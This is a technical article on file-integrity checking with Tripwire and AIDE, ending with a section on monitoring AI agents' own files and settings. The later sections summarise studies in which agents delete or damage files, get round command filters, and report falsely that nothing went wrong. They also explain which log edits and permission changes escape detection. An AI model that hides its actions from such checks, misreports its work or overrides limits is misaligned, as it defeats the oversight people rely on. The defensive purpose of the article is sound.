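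Barnard (2009), in *Why do all of the files in /etc get changed*, had accidentally told Tripwire to ignore nothing in `/etc`, while his other file systems used the `ReadOnly` mask, which ignores ctime. After each full backup, Tripwire reported everything in `/etc` and nothing elsewhere. This shows that leaving out ctime prevents these unwanted reports, though it doesn't prove that Tripwire's developers left it out for that reason.

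Leaving out ctime also loses evidence. If somebody makes a private key readable for four minutes and then restores its mode, `ReadOnly` reports nothing. The same is true if an intruder edits `/.rhosts`, restores the contents and sets the mtime back.

### Attributes that Tripwire doesn't list

Tripwire's property list has 18 letters, four of them for hashes. None stands for ACLs, security labels, file capabilities, other extended attributes or inode flags such as immutable, so even `IgnoreNone` can't compare these attributes directly.

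On ext4, changing any of them updates the file's ctime, so `c` is often the only property that can reveal the change. If somebody gives an archiving tool in `/usr/bin` the capability to bypass file permissions, `ReadOnly` reports nothing. `IgnoreNone` reports a new ctime, but an administrator needs another program, such as `getcap`, to find out what changed.

Debian's Tripwire policy, *twpol.txt*, uses different masks for different kinds of file. Critical files get `$(IgnoreNone)-SHa`, which leaves out two of the hashes and the atime but keeps the ctime. Programs get `ReadOnly`, so this policy would miss the new capability on the archiving tool. Anyone using Tripwire to protect programs on Linux should add `c` to the mask and schedule backups outside the period being checked.

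The policy leaves a larger gap for configuration files that change infrequently but are read often. It assigns them `Dynamic`, which ignores the atime, as it should for files read this often, but also ignores the mtime, size and hashes. If an agent changes a payment limit from 500 to 900 by writing directly to the existing file, Tripwire reports nothing. If the agent's editor replaces the file, Tripwire will usually report a new inode number, so detection depends on how the editor saves. The mask should include a hash for any run that shouldn't alter configuration.

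The sources differ on `Device`, which is for files that Tripwire shouldn't open. The policy guide gives it the mask `+pugs`, while Linux Journal gives `+pugsdr`, where `r` stands for the numbers that identify the device. Without `r`, Tripwire can miss that someone has replaced `/dev/urandom` with a device that supplies only zeros. An administrator can write `$(Device)+rt` to make sure Tripwire compares the device numbers and the file type.

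Adding a file to a directory changes the directory's mtime and ctime, so a single new file can produce two entries in the report. The configuration manual that Debian distributes describes a setting called loose directory checking, which is off by default. When it is on, Tripwire ignores every directory's size, link count, block count, timestamps and hashes, but the mask can still cover its mode, owner and group. This removes the duplicate entries, but it also removes evidence that a temporary file existed during the run.

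### Why files changed unexpectedly

Tripwire's first testers found that files changed much more often than its designers had assumed. Kim and Spafford (1994) recall in *Writing, Supporting, and Evaluating Tripwire* that the test version couldn't update individual entries in the baseline database, so an administrator had to rebuild all of it after each small change to a file to get a clean report.

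Kim and Spafford received the first complaint in September 1992, shortly after testing began, and ignored it as an exceptional case. After many similar complaints, they added a command for updating single entries before the official release in November. A more convenient interactive version became official in December 1993, though they still worried that easy updates could make administrators careless with the baseline.

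Kim and Spafford had heard of at least seven cases in which Tripwire revealed an intruder, and of dozens of sites that used it to enforce their own rules. Some administrators found hundreds of changed programs, then learned that another administrator had changed them without telling anyone. One site discovered a failing disk. These accounts came from people who chose to write in, so they can't be used to estimate the rate of false alarms, but they show that an unexplained change is often somebody's legitimate work.

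Maintenance programs could change metadata across a whole disk at once. The announcement of Tripwire 1.2 on Bugtraq, a security mailing list, reported that a program called `fsirand` changed all the inode numbers at some sites that used NFS. Since `R` compares inode numbers, every file with that mask would appear in the report. Kim and Spafford (1994) offered a script that replaced only the inode numbers in the baseline. This is safer than rebuilding the baseline, because any other change on the disk will still appear in the next report.

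Kim caused a similar incident while testing hash functions. A small programming mistake touched every file on Purdue's main instructional computers, which marked them all for backup. The computing centre ran short of backup media, and its staff made several panicked phone calls at two in the morning.

Even a suitable template can need adjusting. Many machines rotate their logs every week, either by renaming the old log and creating a new one, which changes the inode number, or by copying the old log and emptying the original, which reduces its size. With `Growing`, Tripwire reports both changes, although neither is a sign of tampering.

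### How much tuning users needed

Kim and Spafford thought a checker that produced 300 lines a day from each machine would defeat its own purpose. Mourani, in *Configure the /etc/tw.config file*, warns that "extensive testing and experience are necessary" before the reports become usable. The policy guide likewise presents its rules only as a starting point and urges administrators to write a policy for the "eccentricities" of their own machines.

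The criticism is that somebody has to predict which attributes of which files will change, and do this again for every machine. A fixed policy also goes out of date when somebody installs a new service, because the service's logs and temporary files may inherit a mask meant for files that never change.

The number of machines made this harder. One administrator wanted to run the test version on 700 Sun workstations, which would have required 700 configuration files. Kim and Spafford therefore added conditions to the configuration language, so that one file could contain rules for particular machines. They had suggested that each machine's configuration include a core file of common rules, but users' reports indicated that administrators shared one file among all their machines, with exceptions for individual hosts. These files apparently stayed manageable because they usually had few entries.

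The designers also underestimated how many files people would monitor. Spafford (2022) recalls in *Tripwire* that he and Kim had expected several hundred at most. One user sent them a listing of 15 databases totaling 45 megabytes, and they concluded that their estimate of database size had been wrong by three orders of magnitude.

Some administrators of workstations with small local disks used a one-character configuration, `/`, which applies the default mask to everything on the local disk. Some sites needed nothing more on any of their machines. This probably worked because so few files on those disks changed. On a busy server, it would report every active log.

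Tuning the policy can hide an intrusion. If an administrator installs a new policy with `twadmin --create-polfile`, Tripwire has to build a new database, and any change an intruder has made since the last check becomes part of the new baseline. The Tripwire manual therefore recommends `tripwire --update-policy` for later changes. An administrator who needs to rebuild the database should first run a check with the old policy and explain every difference it reports.

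## How AIDE's rules match attributes to kinds of file

AIDE, a free integrity checker, can compare the ACLs, security labels, file capabilities and inode flags that Tripwire can't. Its configuration file, `aide.conf`, consists mainly of rules, each with a path pattern and an attribute expression, which is AIDE's name for a selection mask. A plus sign adds an attribute and a minus sign removes one, so `R-c` means everything in the group `R` except ctime. The groups below come from Debian's *aide.conf* manual page for version 0.19.3 (January 2026). Debian's package page lists newer releases, up to 0.19.5, which may differ in detail.

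### What R, L and X contain

AIDE's groups `R` and `L` share their names with two of Tripwire's templates but include more attributes.

| Code | What AIDE compares | In `R` | In `L` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `p` | Permissions and other mode bits | yes | yes |
| `ftype` | File type | yes | yes |
| `u`, `g` | Owner and group | yes | yes |
| `i` | Inode number | yes | yes |
| `n` | Number of hard links | yes | yes |
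| `l` | Text of a symbolic link | yes | yes |
| `X` | ACL, SELinux label, extended attributes, inode flags, file capabilities | yes | yes |
| `s` | Size | yes | no |
| `m` | mtime | yes | no |
| `c` | ctime | yes | no |
| `sha3_256` | A 256-bit hash of the contents | yes | no |
| `a` | atime | no | no |
| `b` | Block count | no | no |

`R` is for files that shouldn't change. Unlike Tripwire's `ReadOnly`, it includes ctime, so AIDE reports a private key whose mode somebody changed and then restored. AIDE also reports every file whose atime a backup program has reset, because the reset updates ctime. `R` leaves out atime, so a trap file needs `R+a`.

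`L` is for logs and other files whose contents change. If somebody empties a log without replacing the file, `L` reports nothing.

AIDE gained the attributes in `X` over several releases. According to AIDE's *NEWS* (2025), version 0.13 added extended attributes and SELinux labels, version 0.15 added inode flags and the file type, and version 0.17, in January 2021, added file capabilities. Version 0.19, in April 2025, added the file-system type, `fstype`, which would change if somebody mounted a different kind of file system over a protected directory. None of the default groups includes `fstype`, so an administrator has to add it by name.

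Each attribute in `X` also depends on a library that AIDE can be compiled without. If a build lacks the ACL library and an agent adds an ACL entry that leaves the mode unchanged, AIDE reports only a new ctime under `R` and nothing under `L`. The same `aide.conf` can therefore cover different attributes on two machines. `aide --version` lists the attributes a build supports. According to AIDE's *Releases*, AIDE has also warned about rules that name unsupported attributes since version 0.18.2. But `X` includes only the attributes the build supports, so a rule that uses it may not trigger the warning.

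Version 0.19 also changed the hash in `R` from MD5 to SHA3-256. A baseline from an older version may contain only MD5 values, so AIDE tries to calculate the old hash for the current file as well. Otherwise, AIDE could miss an edit made just before the upgrade.

### Relaxing the full set

The manual page suggests a group called `Full` and ends its rule list with `/ 0 Full`, which applies the group to every path that doesn't have a more specific rule. The zero makes the rule cover every type of file. Debian's package adopted a similar approach in 2006. Until then, its default configuration had made only superficial checks of the parts of the disk that don't change. Haber (2024), in *aide 0.19.3 1 NEWS*, describes the new policy as "allow only changes that we know are harmless". Under this policy, a forgotten exception causes a false alarm rather than a gap in coverage.

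Debian gives two definitions of `Full`, and only one includes atime. The other uses the group `Checksums`, which the manual page never defines, so an administrator who copies it has to define that group first. A rule that covers the whole disk is better without atime. AIDE opens files with `O_NOATIME` where it can, to avoid changing their atimes. Debian's daily AIDE job stopped running as root in 2023 and may not be allowed to use that flag on other accounts' files, so an administrator may want to check whether AIDE changes those atimes itself.

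The other suggested groups relax `Full` for files and directories that change in known ways.

| Group | What it drops | Example | Tampering it can't report |
|---|---|---|---|
| `VarTime` | All timestamps | `ca-certificates.crt`, whose times change but whose contents don't | A change that somebody reversed before the check |
| `VarInode` | Timestamps and inode number | `/var/lib/nfs/etab`, which a service recreates with the same contents | Replacement by an identical copy |
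| `VarFile` | Timestamps, inode number, size, block count and hashes | `/etc/resolv.conf`, whose contents change | Any edit to the contents |
| `VarDir` | Timestamps, size and block count of a directory | `/var/lib/snmp`, where files come and go | A file that existed only between the two recordings |
| `RecreatedDir` | The same as `VarDir`, and the inode number | `/run/samba`, which a service recreates | A different directory in the same place, if its owner and permissions match |

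Even the first relaxation, `VarTime`, loses the evidence that only ctime provides. For example, `ca-certificates.crt` lists the certificate authorities that the machine trusts. If a maintenance script briefly makes this file writable by everyone, AIDE reports nothing at the next check under `VarTime`. A process that opened the file while it was writable can still add a false authority later. AIDE will detect that edit from the hash, but by then the machine may have trusted a fake website.

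With `VarInode`, AIDE also misses a replacement that leaves running programs using the old file, because it can't distinguish this from the routine recreation the group is meant to allow.

`VarDir` compares few attributes, but AIDE can still detect changes to the directory's contents. If the final `Full` rule covers the files inside, AIDE reports new and missing files individually. On ext4, a new subdirectory also raises the parent's link count, which both directory groups compare. `RecreatedDir` is weaker because an account with write access to the parent directory can move the original directory away and put its own in its place. If that account also owned the original, the replacement's owner may match too.

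An administrator who writes a custom group needs to know which attributes change together. *The AIDE manual* (Lehti, Haber and colleagues) suggests comparing only the inode number, link count and ctime of a device file whose owner changes often. But changing the owner also updates the ctime, so this mask would still raise an alarm every time. Comparing `ftype+i+n` (file type, inode number and link count) avoids this.

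### The same file under VarFile and R

`/etc/resolv.conf` lists the servers that a machine uses to translate names such as `example.com` into network addresses. Network management software may rewrite it whenever the machine joins a different network.

Suppose root owns the file, its mode is 0644, and it contains the line `nameserver 192.0.2.10`. The following table compares three changes, each starting from this baseline.

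| Change | `R` reports | `VarFile` reports |
|---|---|---|
| A program writes `192.0.2.20` in place of the old address | Hash, mtime, ctime | Nothing |
| Somebody changes the mode from 0644 to 0666 | Mode, ctime | Mode |
| Somebody changes the owner from `root` to `agent` | Owner, ctime | Owner |

The size stays the same in the first row because both addresses have ten characters. If the program replaced the file instead of writing to it, AIDE would also report the inode number under `R`. After the mode change, AIDE may also report the ACL under both groups, since a basic ACL repeats the permission bits.

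With `VarFile`, AIDE reports when somebody gains the ability to rewrite `resolv.conf`, but not when they rewrite it. An agent that can already write to the file can change the nameserver address to that of its own server, which could then send users to a fake login page. `R` is the better choice for a 30-minute run in which nobody expects the network settings to change, and at worst the administrator has to explain one legitimate update.

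### How the log rules follow a rotation

An active log grows constantly, and rotation then renames it, compresses it and eventually deletes it. The suggested rules try to accept all of this and still report tampering. They assume that the program `logrotate` renames the log (instead of copying it) and waits until the following rotation to compress it. For a log called `foo.log`, the stages are:

1. A service adds lines to `foo.log`. The rule is `Full+growing+ANF+I`.
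2. `logrotate` renames the file to `foo.log.1`, and the service starts a new `foo.log`. The rule for `foo.log.1` is `Full`.
3. At the next rotation, `logrotate` compresses `foo.log.1` into `foo.log.2.gz`. The rule is `Full+I+compressed`.
4. Later rotations rename it to `foo.log.3.gz`, then `foo.log.4.gz` and so on. The rule is `Full+I`.
5. `logrotate` deletes the oldest file, `foo.log.6.gz`. The rule is `Full+ARF`.

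The `growing` attribute makes AIDE ignore a larger size or block count and later timestamps. A smaller size still counts as a change. AIDE also checks that the old contents are still at the start of the file. Let $n$ be the file's size in the baseline, $h$ its hash in the baseline, and $y$ its current contents. AIDE ignores the changed hash only if

$$H(y_{1..n}) = h$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $y_{1..n}$ is the first $n$ bytes of the current file.

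Suppose `foo.log` has 1,000 bytes in the baseline. An intruder deletes a 60-byte line from the middle without replacing the file, and the service then adds 460 bytes. The log now has 1,400 bytes, so the size alone looks like normal growth. But its first 1,000 bytes consist of 940 old bytes and 60 new ones, so their hash doesn't match $h$, and AIDE reports the file.

Now suppose the service adds 460 bytes to the log after the baseline, and the intruder deletes an 80-byte line from that new part. The log has 1,380 bytes and its first 1,000 are intact, so AIDE reports nothing. An agent hiding what it did during a run would delete lines from this new part. Protecting them requires sending each line to another machine as the service writes it.

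The default group for growing files, `>`, lacks this protection because it includes `growing` and the size but no hash. It reports a log that has shrunk but misses an edit to the old lines if the file is at least as large as before.

The `I` attribute lets AIDE recognize renamed files. AIDE searches the baseline for the inode number of the file now at a path. If that number appears under another name in the same directory, and the other selected attributes match, AIDE treats the file as moved. It ignores a moved file's ctime, since renaming updates ctime on ext4.

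Compression creates a new file with a new inode number, so AIDE can't use `I` to track the log. With `compressed`, AIDE unpacks the new `.gz` file, hashes the result and looks for that hash among the uncompressed files in the baseline. It ignores differences in the inode number, size, block count and ctime. If an intruder edits the old log before `logrotate` compresses it, the hash won't match, and AIDE will report the file.

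The last two attributes, `ANF` and `ARF`, keep new files and removed files, respectively, out of the report. An intruder can therefore delete `foo.log.6.gz` early without triggering an alarm. The active log's rule doesn't include `ARF`, so AIDE reports a missing `foo.log`.

The log rules make ctime much less useful as evidence. With `growing`, AIDE ignores any later ctime, even if the log hasn't grown. If an agent makes a private log readable by everyone for an hour and then restores its mode, AIDE reports nothing. AIDE still reports a changed ctime on older logs between rotations, when their names and contents should stay the same.

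### When the log rules fail

The manual page lists three cases that these rules can't handle. The list still refers to AIDE 0.18, so newer versions may have fixed some of them.

- With logrotate's `copytruncate` option, `logrotate` copies `foo.log` to `foo.log.1` and then cuts the original to zero bytes. The inode number stays with `foo.log`, so AIDE can't recognize the copy as the old log. The active log has also shrunk, just as it would if an intruder had emptied it. The manual page recommends avoiding this option.
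- With `nodelaycompress`, `logrotate` compresses the log immediately after renaming it. AIDE can't follow both steps at once, and the manual page recommends `delaycompress`.
- If a service never writes to its log, every file in the series is empty and identical, so AIDE can't tell which one moved where. A script can avoid this by writing a timestamp at the start of each new log.

AIDE may also report `foo.log.1` if it runs just after a rotation, while the service is still writing to the renamed file.

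The suggested rules need testing because AIDE starts its search for a moved file from the new name, yet the rules for `foo.log.1` and `foo.log.6.gz` don't include `I`. Running AIDE before and after one real log rotation will show whether those two files cause alarms. Administrators who use Debian's packaged configuration should also review their local log rules, because in June Haber (2026) removed the configuration's older method of handling logs.

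### Leaving an attribute out or hiding it in the report

AIDE offers two ways to stop reporting an attribute. An administrator can leave it out of a rule, so AIDE doesn't record it for the files the rule covers. Or AIDE can record the attribute in the baseline and hide any difference when it writes the report.

AIDE's `e2fsattrs` attribute covers all inode flags together, so a rule can't include the immutable flag and leave out the indexed-directory flag. If an administrator removes `e2fsattrs` because a growing directory keeps causing alarms, AIDE will also stop detecting when someone clears the immutable flag on a configuration file.

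The setting `report_ignore_e2fsattrs=VNIE` hides individual flags instead. In Canonical's *aide.conf*, the four letters stand for verity (which the file calls "verify"), inline data, indexed directory and encryption. The value `NIe` is safer for most machines because AIDE then still reports `V` and `E`.

Hiding a difference is reversible as long as the administrator keeps the baseline. Suppose somebody replaces a verity-protected program with an ordinary copy while `V` is hidden. The administrator can later remove `V` from the setting and rerun the check, and AIDE will report the lost flag. If the rule had left out `e2fsattrs`, the baseline would contain no flags to compare.

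Hiding an attribute affects every file in the report, whereas leaving it out of a rule affects only the files that rule covers. Two upgrades could cause many false alarms at the next check. Version 0.16.2 began recording more kinds of extended attributes, and version 0.18.4 corrected how AIDE handles them on symbolic links. An administrator could silence these alarms with `report_ignore_changed_attrs=xattrs`, but AIDE's release notes warn that this also hides unexpected changes to other files. It is safer to run a last check with the old version, explain any differences, and build a new baseline after the upgrade.

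AIDE's one-line summary of a changed file shows which method is in effect. A letter means an attribute changed, a dot means it matched, a colon means AIDE ignored it, and a space means AIDE didn't check it.

Hiding also provides a way to separate ctime differences from more serious ones. AIDE can write several reports from one check, and a report setting affects only the reports listed after it:

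```
report_url=file:/root/aide-full.log
report_ignore_changed_attrs=c
report_url=stdout
```

The log in `/root` lists every difference, including files where only the ctime changed. The on-screen report omits those files. Adding `report_force_attrs=c` before the last line makes AIDE print the new ctime on the screen as well, but only for files that changed in some other way.

### Which rule applies to a file

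The pattern in a rule is a regular expression, which describes a set of strings. An exclamation mark before the pattern means "exclude". AIDE matches the pattern from the start of the path but not necessarily to the end, so the rule `!/var/adm/utmp` also excludes a directory called `/var/adm/utmp_root_kit`. Adding a dollar sign, as in `!/var/adm/utmp$`, limits the exclusion to the exact name.

If several rules match a path, the order of the lines is only part of what decides between them. AIDE arranges the rules in a tree that resembles the directory tree, and places each rule as deep as it can while keeping it above every file that the rule might match. For each file, AIDE starts at the deepest relevant directory and works upwards. Within one directory, it uses the first rule that matches. Consider these three rules:

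```
/ Full
/etc$ VarDir
/etc/resolv.conf$ VarFile
```

The file `/etc/resolv.conf` gets `VarFile`, even though that rule comes last, because the rule belongs to `/etc` and AIDE looks there first. The directory `/etc` is itself an entry in the root directory, where AIDE has placed the other two rules. `/ Full` comes first, so `/etc` gets `Full`, and AIDE reports the directory's mtime and ctime whenever a program replaces `resolv.conf`. Writing the most general rules last, as Lehti and colleagues recommend, solves this.

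A rule can also specify a file type. With the following pair, AIDE ignores the timestamps and inode numbers of directories in `/run` but compares them for everything else:

```
/run d R-m-c-i
/run R
```

The suggested `VarFile` rule for `resolv.conf` applies only to regular files. On many machines that use systemd to manage name lookups, `/etc/resolv.conf` is a symbolic link, so the rule doesn't match and the link gets `Full` from the last rule. The file it points to needs its own rule.

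Restricting rules by type could leave a gap when a file's type changes. Suppose the only rule is `/ d,f R`, which covers directories and regular files, and an agent replaces a configuration file with a symbolic link. No rule covers the link, but since version 0.19 AIDE reports the original file as removed, because it no longer applies the rules to entries already in the baseline.

The same version added restrictions by file-system type, which only work on Linux. They suit attributes that mean little on certain disks. FAT file systems store neither a ctime nor permanent inode numbers, so an administrator could put this rule before the general one:

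`/ =vfat R-c-i`

AIDE then compares neither attribute for files on a FAT drive but still compares both on the main disk.

Exclusions changed in version 0.19 as well. In earlier versions, `!/dev$` excluded the directory `/dev` and everything in it. It now excludes only the directory itself, and `-/dev$` excludes the contents too. An `aide.conf` from an older version may therefore report the contents of directories that an administrator thought were excluded. Debian's manual page describes the new behaviour but still includes an example with the old meaning. The command `aide --path-check` shows how AIDE treats a given path and file type, so an administrator can find such mistakes without scanning the whole disk.

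## What experiments with AI agents show

AIDE's suggested rules allow for logs, upgrades and services that recreate their own files. They need a further allowance for an AI agent that rewrites its own notes and settings. Chen and colleagues ran AIDE on the files of such an agent to test how well it separates attacks from ordinary work. AIDE flagged 52 of 55 runs that contained an attack, but also 32 of 60 runs in which the agent did nothing wrong.

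### AIDE on files that an agent may change

The agent was a simplified version of OpenClaw, an assistant that runs on its user's computer. It keeps its memory, instructions and settings in ordinary text files and reads them to decide how to act. Chen and colleagues gave it four kinds of work, and the amount it wrote varied widely between them.

| Workload | Ordinary sessions | Average number of its own files changed per session |
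|---|---|---|
| Coding | 60 | 0.15 |
| Research | 60 | 0.83 |
| Operations, such as changing settings | 66 | 2.09 |
| General assistance | 50 | 0.74 |

The averages count some groups of related files as one. To measure false alarms, the researchers set aside 60 of the 236 sessions, in which the agent performed 20 tasks three times each. They chose the tasks before scoring any detector, so they couldn't pick sessions that favored a particular detector.

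In 35 of the 55 attack runs, the language model made the harmful writes. In the other 20, the researchers directly changed a file's metadata or its name in the directory, using the agent's account. Those 20 runs test whether a detector can catch such a change, but not how easily an attacker could get a model to make one.

AIDE compared `p+i+n+u+g+s+m+c+sha256`, which means the mode, inode number, link count, owner, group, size, mtime, ctime and a hash of the contents. This is close to AIDE's `R` group but leaves out the file type, the text of symbolic links and everything in `X`, though ctime partly makes up for these omissions.

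Chen and colleagues don't identify the three attacks that AIDE missed. A gap in the mask is unlikely to explain them, since AIDE compared both ctime and the inode number. The choice of paths or the timing of the recordings seems more likely, but the published results aren't enough to confirm the cause. AIDE caught at least 17 of the 20 direct changes to metadata and names, since it missed only three attacks in total.

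The results cover the mask as a whole, so they don't show how many attacks AIDE would have caught without the inode number, for example, or without ctime.

### What the false alarms mean

The agent changed its own files in 32 of the 60 ordinary runs, and AIDE raised a false alarm in all 32. It flagged none of the other 28.

An alarm on these files therefore says little about whether an attack took place. It is only about 1.8 times as likely in an attack run as in an ordinary one:

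$$\frac{P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{attack})}{P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{ordinary run})} = \frac{52/55}{32/60} \approx 1.8$$

If one run in 100 contained an attack, AIDE would raise about nine true alarms and 528 false ones over 1,000 runs, so people would soon stop reading its reports.

Removing metadata from the mask wouldn't have helped much, because an agent that adds a line to its memory file also changes the file's hash. In an earlier version of the study, Chen and colleagues simulated a checker that compared only the hash, size and mode. It flagged 76% to 99% of the agent's legitimate writes, depending on the workload.

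The 53% false-alarm rate mostly measures how often this agent had a good reason to write to its own files, so it doesn't apply to files that the agent must never change. If a rule forbids the agent to touch `service.conf`, an alarm caused by the agent's edit is correct, whatever the agent's reason.

The 28 runs without a write are the better guide for protected files, and they are encouraging. AIDE was comparing ctime and inode numbers, two of the noisier attributes, and neither raised an alarm. But 28 runs are few. If they were independent, the highest false-alarm rate $p$ that fits the result at 95% confidence would satisfy

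$$(1-p)^{28} = 0.05$$

which gives a $p$ of about 10%. The runs weren't fully independent, because the agent repeated each task three times, so the real uncertainty is larger. They also took place on a test machine, where scheduled backups and other users are less likely to interfere.

Which files count as protected depends on the agent's job. A simulation in the earlier version of the study made all five of the agent's instruction files read-only. This didn't interfere with coding or research, but success on the operations workload fell to 61% because that agent had to update `TOOLS.md`, a file that describes its tools. An administrator could therefore treat `TOOLS.md` as protected state for a coding agent, but doing the same for an operations agent would cause false alarms when the agent updated the file.

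### Detectors that look for unusual writes

Another way to reduce false alarms is to flag only changes that look unusual. Chen and colleagues tested detectors that learn how much an agent normally writes to each file and how often. One of them scores a write as

$$\max\left(\frac{|\delta - \mu_s|}{\sigma_s},\ \frac{|\log \Delta t - \mu_t|}{\sigma_t}\right)$$

Here $\delta$ is the change in the file's size and $\Delta t$ is the time since the last similar operation on it. The averages $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$ come from ordinary sessions. A high score means the write was unusually large, unusually small or oddly timed.

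Suppose an agent's additions to its memory average 120 bytes, with a standard deviation of 60. An attacker's 150-byte addition is half a standard deviation above the average, so it passes a check of size and timing if its timing is also normal.

The next table compares AIDE with two detectors of this kind and with two that monitor system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. The second column gives the 95% confidence interval for the share of attack runs that each tool detected.

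| Detector | Attack runs detected | False alarms in 32 runs with a write | False alarms in 28 runs without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 87.5–100% | 32 | 0 |
| Falco, which applies rules to system calls | 66.7–88.7% | 21 | 0 |
| STIDE, which looks for unfamiliar sequences of system calls | 100% | 32 | 26 |
| Statistical score, fitted to each workload | 70.8–100% of the runs it covers | 7 | 0 |
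| Decision tree trained on earlier attacks | 41.9–90% of the runs it covers | 3 | 0 |

The detectors in the last two rows do much better than AIDE on false alarms, but they need a write whose size and timing they can measure. Only 23 of the 55 attack runs had one, so even a perfect detector of this kind would catch at most 42% of the attacks. It couldn't detect someone removing a file's read permission, for example, because no bytes change.

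In the earlier version, the statistical detector also caught only 27% of edits of four bytes or fewer to the operations agent's memory, whereas a hash catches all of them. Scoring writes makes sense for files that an agent updates all day. If the agent must leave a file alone, scoring misses some edits in order to allow for legitimate writes, which that file rarely receives.

### Permission changes that make a file disappear

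A Deny attack, which makes a file unreadable, can leave an agent working from defaults or with only part of its settings.

The agent that Chen and colleagues tested reads its instruction files once, at the start of a session, and doesn't reload them before each step, so a brief attack at startup can affect the whole session. Suppose an instruction file with mode 0644 forbids the agent to delete customer records. Somebody changes the mode to 0000 just before a session starts and restores it a few seconds later. If the software ignores the failed read, the agent works for the whole session without the rule. If the file's metadata is recorded before the change and again after the mode is restored, the two recordings differ only in ctime.

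A log of metadata changes cannot replace comparing the mode. In the earlier version of the study, Chen and colleagues watched the agent's files with inotify, a Linux service that notifies programs of changes. Inotify reports changes to permissions, timestamps and ownership as the same kind of event. The operations agent's ordinary work produced exactly 60 such events on its instruction files, and 60 more on its settings, in every series of 30 tasks. On the general assistant's memory files, similar routine events hid many of the attacks, and the statistical detector caught only 55% of the permission changes, compared with all of them on the other three workloads.

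Because a fingerprint records values, a mode change from 0644 to 0000 is easy to distinguish from a new timestamp. The routine events suggest that ctime will cause false alarms on some agents' own files, so it is worth checking how a particular agent behaves before relying on ctime.

### Read-only files that an agent can still replace

Chen and colleagues tried six operations on a memory file under five protective configurations, starting with a fresh file each time. The operations included overwriting the file, truncating it, deleting it and renaming another file over it. When only the file itself was read-only, the agent's account could still replace or delete it, because those operations depend on permission to change the parent directory.

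The earlier version of the study was a simulation that looked up each file's permissions in a table, and it counted deletion as blocked once a file was read-only. The later test performed the operations and examined the file afterwards. A call that returned without an error counted as a success only if the file had changed.

A matching read-only mode is weak evidence that a file is intact. An agent can replace a 0444 file with another that has the same mode and owner, so the fingerprint still needs the file's hash and the parent directory's permissions.

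The test shows that a file's read-only bit is not a reason to leave it out of the fingerprint. The test covered only one memory file, so it doesn't rank every possible protection on Linux.

### What people report when agents damage files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026, mostly from GitHub issue trackers. The reports give evidence of what goes wrong in ordinary use, which laboratory attacks don't show. They include 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated exploits, and 83 weaknesses without a demonstrated effect.

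Among the 207 incidents and exploits, 44% involved writing to files, 39% involved deleting them and 17% involved leaking secrets. A hash and a list of names would detect most damage in the first two groups, so the hash and list come first in any fingerprint. They wouldn't detect a leak, because reading a key changes nothing except perhaps the file's atime, and the atime doesn't show whether the agent sent the key to anyone.

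These figures don't include a rate for permission changes, because the classification has no category for them. An agent that makes a settings file writable by everyone doesn't clearly belong in any of the three groups. Public reports also depend on somebody noticing the harm. Users noticed it immediately in 83% of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell. But users are more likely to notice a missing home directory than a file whose mode has changed to 0666, because the file still works exactly as it did before. The lack of a figure therefore doesn't show that permission changes are rare.

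The reports are more useful for deciding which paths to protect. In 42% of the cases where the scope was known, the harm reached beyond the agent's project to system files, personal files or secrets. A fingerprint of the project directory alone would have missed this harm. One agent damaged a settings file while installing a server, then deleted the file, and the user lost the settings and access tokens for every server configured there.

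Agents' own accounts are a poor substitute for a comparison. Where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and made false claims about what had happened in another 11%. Immediately after erasing a file, one agent reported that no problems had occurred.

Command filters are also unreliable. Zhong and colleagues found that these filters contributed to 52 of the 290 reports, often because a different command could produce the same effect. A filter that blocks `rm` and `chmod` doesn't stop a Python script from deleting a file or changing its mode. Comparing a file's mode before and after the run detects a change whichever program made it.

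### Checking the result of each task and command

Zhong and colleagues also built a program that tests agents on small tasks. It starts each task in a fresh directory, answers the agent's requests for permission according to a fixed policy, and compares the final files with the expected ones, including whether each file exists, what it contains and what permissions it has.

The permission check can catch mistakes that the existence and content checks miss. Suppose an agent edits a script with mode 0755 by writing a new copy with mode 0644 and renaming it over the original. The script exists and its contents are correct, but nobody can run it directly any more.

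The published results don't show how often this happens. They give overall success rates for 112 routine tasks, and none of the 18 operations in those tasks is a permission change. A check of the final files would also miss an agent that widened a file's permissions and then restored them.

YoloFS, a file system for agents by Zhong and colleagues, reduces that problem for changes to file contents. It takes a snapshot after every command and keeps all changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. A checker could likewise take a fingerprint after each command. If an agent makes a private key readable with one command and restores its mode with another, the fingerprint taken between them shows the exposure. If a single script does both, ctime is again the only evidence.

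In a further test, 11 routine commands had hidden side effects, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it saw a list of changed files after each command and undid the damage in eight tasks. It accepted the changes in the other three, including one where an installation script overwrote two settings files. The agent considered this "safe and expected for a dependency installation". YoloFS still let the user reject the changes. So a list of changed files helps an agent notice mistakes, but the agent shouldn't be the one to decide whether a change to protected state is acceptable.

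In an August 2026 study of agents that edit business records, 18 of 20 damage events left the field named by the goal untouched, so a check of that field alone would have missed them. The proportion doesn't transfer to files, but it is easy to make the same mistake with them, for example by hashing only the file an agent was asked to edit and ignoring its permissions and neighbouring files.

### Whether an agent's settings rule out metadata changes

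*AuthorityLens* gives reasons to be careful about leaving permissions out of the fingerprint just because the agent runs in a restricted mode. It examines 13 configurations of three coding agents (Codex, OpenCode and Gemini CLI) and determines which of 599 outcomes each configuration allows, and whose participation each outcome requires. The outcomes include 24 changes to permissions and metadata.

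In Codex's Full Access mode, the agent can bring about all 599 outcomes, including all 24 of those changes, without anyone's approval. The two more cautious modes still allow 597 outcomes, which must include at least 22 of the 24 changes, but in those modes 279 outcomes also need approval from the user or from a second model that reviews requests.

The name of a mode can be misleading. OpenCode's Plan mode restricts the agent's built-in editing tool, but the agent can still change files through shell commands. Plan allows the same 537 outcomes as the normal Build mode, none of which requires the user's approval. Gemini CLI's Plan mode removes the shell and allows only 76 outcomes.

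How often agents make harmful permission changes is unknown, because these figures show only what an agent could do and the public reports lack the relevant category.

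## Building a fingerprint and testing it before use

Before relying on a fingerprint, an administrator should test how often it raises an alarm when the agent has done nothing wrong, and whether it reports deliberate changes. Both tests take little work on a small directory.

Suppose an agent has to read a service's log and explain why some messages never arrived. It must leave the service's directory, `/srv/relay`, unchanged. The agent runs under the account `agent`, which owns the directory and most of its contents because an earlier task was to install the service. The directory has four entries:

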